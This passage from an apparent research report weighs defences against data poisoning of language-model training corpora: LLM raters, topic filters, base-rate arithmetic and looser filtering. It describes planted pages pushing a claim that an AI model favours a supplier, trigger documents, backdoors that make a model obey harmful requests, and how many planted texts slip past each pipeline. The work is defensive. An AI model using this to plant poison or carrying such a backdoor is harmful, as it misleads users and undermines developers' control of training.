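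They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kimi-K2 agreed with the reviewers' majority on 80% of the documents. If Kimi-K2 and the reviewers had each kept their number of "defective" labels but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on about 53%. Kimi-K2's kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.57.

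| Rater | Documents called defective | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 0.48 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 0.57 |
| Human reviewers, among themselves | 68.0% | 0.92 |

Three of the models came close to the reviewers' overall defect rate but flagged different documents than the reviewers did. A developer who checked only the total would have thought the models worked. They did worst on broken logic and on real functions used wrongly, which a reader can find only by following the whole document, and better on false facts and invented functions. The team used one untuned prompt, so a better prompt or a stronger model would probably raise agreement with the reviewers.

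Simple automatic checks on code did worse. One check compared the names in half of a large code corpus with a list of known names built from the other half. It flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as invented, because a real name missing from the list looks the same as an invented one. Checking only Python's standard library, whose contents are known, doesn't separate poisoned code from genuine code either. Among files that use the library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's refer to something that doesn't exist in it, compared with 3.8% of those in the curated corpus.

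Fact-checking, like Reflection's accuracy check, would have no reference answer for the claim that M favours S. The purchase reports are even harder to catch because they could all be true. Someone could collect 300 real orders from S and leave out the orders from its rivals, and an honest fact-checker would pass every page. Shared-trigger poison also needs no false statements.

The amount of honest text this test would remove is unknown, because all 322 documents that the audit's reviewers read came from Poison Fountain. Fiction, satire, outdated science and pages with ordinary mistakes also contain false statements, so they could fail the test too.

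### Limits on new and unknown sites

A developer could limit the share of text on one subject that comes from sites that are new or that nobody has vouched for. Suppose established sites have 40 pages on how M chooses suppliers, and 100 planted pages on new sites have survived the filters, so 71% of the pages are planted. If new sites may supply at most 20% of the pages on a subject, only ten of the planted pages can stay.

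For most obscure subjects, however, those 40 pages would not exist. If no established site has written about M's suppliers, a percentage limit admits nothing, and the model learns nothing about them from the web. The percentage limit would also shut out the first honest reports about a new company or a local event. A fixed allowance of ten pages would admit ten, possibly all planted. Limits would help most in languages with little text on the web, which Graf and colleagues consider easier to saturate with planted text, but developers working in those languages have the fewest pages to spare.

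The result also depends on what counts as a subject. The Dolma 3 team's 24 topics are too broad, since 300 pages about M and S would be a tiny share of a topic with more than 100 million others. Grouping pages by the companies they name would affect both same-claim and split-fact poison, because every purchase report names M and S. Grouping them by the claim they make would miss the purchase reports, since none of them states the claim. Neither grouping would affect comments on established sites or trigger documents about gardening. No published study appears to have tested such a limit against poison.

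### A topic filter for text about AI

M is an AI model, so a developer could avoid the problem by removing most web text about AI systems and teaching the model about them later from chosen sources. The best evidence on how well a topic filter works comes from biology. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning facts that might help someone build a biological weapon. Their filter had two stages:

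1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the terms from about 15,000 relevant papers, and the team kept only those that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did.
2. A small classifier that read the remaining documents. It had learned from about 198,000 examples, including expert-selected papers, versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that Llama had labelled.

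The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Some runs filtered only with a blocklist, deleting every document that contained two or more of its terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, depending on the test set.

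| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, answers shown | Biology, answers hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the answers hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, and their general ability hardly changed. The version of the filter that needed the most computation used less than 1% as much as training. After 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers, the filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one.

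A similar filter for AI would probably catch the column and the forum answer, which discuss M throughout. It might miss some of the purchase reports, since a page about flour sacks that mentions M once could fall below a two-term minimum. It would also miss trigger documents about gardening. Rewriting by a model would do more against those, though only as an accidental defence.

The filter would also delete honest reporting on M, including any evidence that M really does favour S. It would not protect against planted claims about aircraft or vaccines. A model that was not trained on the claim can still find it through web search. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant paper's abstract.

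O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxic content were sometimes less resistant to attacks. The claim about M and S is knowledge, so the biology result should be a reasonable guide, but a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is closer to a tendency. Tice and colleagues' results don't fit this distinction neatly, because removing most discussion of AI made their models choose bad actions less often.

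The biology experiments also used relatively small models and tested them only with multiple-choice questions on one subject. The team could build the classifier because experts had already assembled a labelled collection. Making that collection and its test questions had cost over $200,000. A filter for pages about AI would need its own labelled examples, though it is much easier to label a page as being about AI than as planted.

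### The arithmetic of rare documents

A test that tries to pick out the planted documents themselves faces a problem that a topic filter avoids. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a test finds all 250 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The wrong flags number about a million, so the share of flags that are right is

250 / (250 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.025%

or one in 4,000. Reading the flagged documents at one minute each would take about eight years of full-time work. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only one honest document in four million.

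The assumed test is much better than any of the models that Zhang and colleagues tried. The published figures imply that Kimi-K2 flagged about 18% of the documents in which the reviewers found no defect. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 180 million documents in a billion. Running a second test on the documents flagged by the assumed test would help if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, because another 0.1% error rate would leave about 1,000 clean documents beside the 250 poisoned ones. But two tests will often wrongly flag the same clean documents.

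The calculation is less discouraging if the developer deletes everything the test flags. That would remove 0.1% of the corpus, far less than O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed without clear harm to general ability. The developer would still not know whether anyone had attacked the corpus. The deletions might also fall heavily on one kind of text, since a test for planted praise of a supplier would mostly flag honest praise of suppliers.

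Curation could also judge documents as a set. A reviewer would look for pages by supposedly unconnected authors that agree on something hardly anyone else mentions, or that appeared online at about the same time. This evidence gets stronger with every page the attacker adds. Embedding-based deduplication doesn't judge sets, because it compares documents by meaning but only in pairs.

### If developers filter less

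All of these proposals add filtering, but developers may come to want less of it, because Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually do better without it. They also tested how much junk a model can tolerate by adding two kinds to their 670-million-token sample. One was strings of words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 random letter sequences, and the other was real web pages with their words shuffled.

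Small models did worse with either kind, but the gap shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages to the sample eventually gave better results than training on the sample alone, except in the run with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The researchers expected that run to catch up too. They suggest that a large model can still learn from a shuffled page which words belong together.

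Unfiltered text is still far from having an advantage on full-size corpora. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat the version cleaned by rules, about three passes over 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never beat the cleaned version on the largest sample. The researchers project that this would take 10³⁰ operations for the whole Common Crawl pool, a figure they reached by two methods of extrapolation. They cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach a tenth of that by 2030.

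The study's experiments used one standard kind of model, with no source weighting and no post-training. The samples were so small that they contained few duplicates. The study therefore provides stronger support for dropping quality filters than for dropping deduplication.

It is also weak evidence about poison, because the researchers measured average performance on ordinary text and benchmarks. A model can predict such text very well and still produce gibberish after a trigger, or favour S when someone asks about M. The junk they added also didn't promote any claim. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with false text when they had a model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into midtraining, hoping to reduce their filtered models' knowledge further. This didn't work, and they suspect that errors introduced separately into each document were too disorganised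 to implant a coherent false belief. The documents in a same-claim poison, by contrast, all promote one belief.

Mohri and colleagues' own theory gives a way to think about such a claim. In their simplified model, a trained network answers a question according to the share of similar training text that supports each answer. If p is the share supporting the right answer, then after filtering it becomes

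p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

where r is the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. Filtering helps only if r is below 1.

For fluent poison, r can be above 1. DCLM's classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English pages, so r is about 3.8 if the real pages stand for right text and Poison Fountain's for wrong text. If 90% of the pages on some question were right before filtering, only about 70% would be right afterwards. In that case, dropping the classifier would improve the balance. FineWeb's steps kept Poison Fountain's text less often than they kept other English pages, so dropping them would make the balance worse. For M and S, hardly any honest pages exist, so the planted ones make up nearly the whole share with or without a filter.

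In that situation the number of planted texts that reach the corpus matters more, and looser filtering raises it. If a developer kept text extraction and deduplication but dropped the other filters, about 216 of 300 planted comments would get in, compared with 12 under Dolma 3's full pipeline. Nearly all of 300 differently worded full pages would get in, compared with about 100 under FineWeb's steps. The number of purchase reports might rise the most, because many are too short to pass today's length rule. Documents with a trigger would get in at about the same rate as the other varied texts, and those that end in gibberish would no longer be filtered out.

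Repeated copies of a full page would gain little as long as the developer kept deduplication. If the developer dropped it as well, all 300 copies would remain in the training data, and the model would probably memorise their wording.
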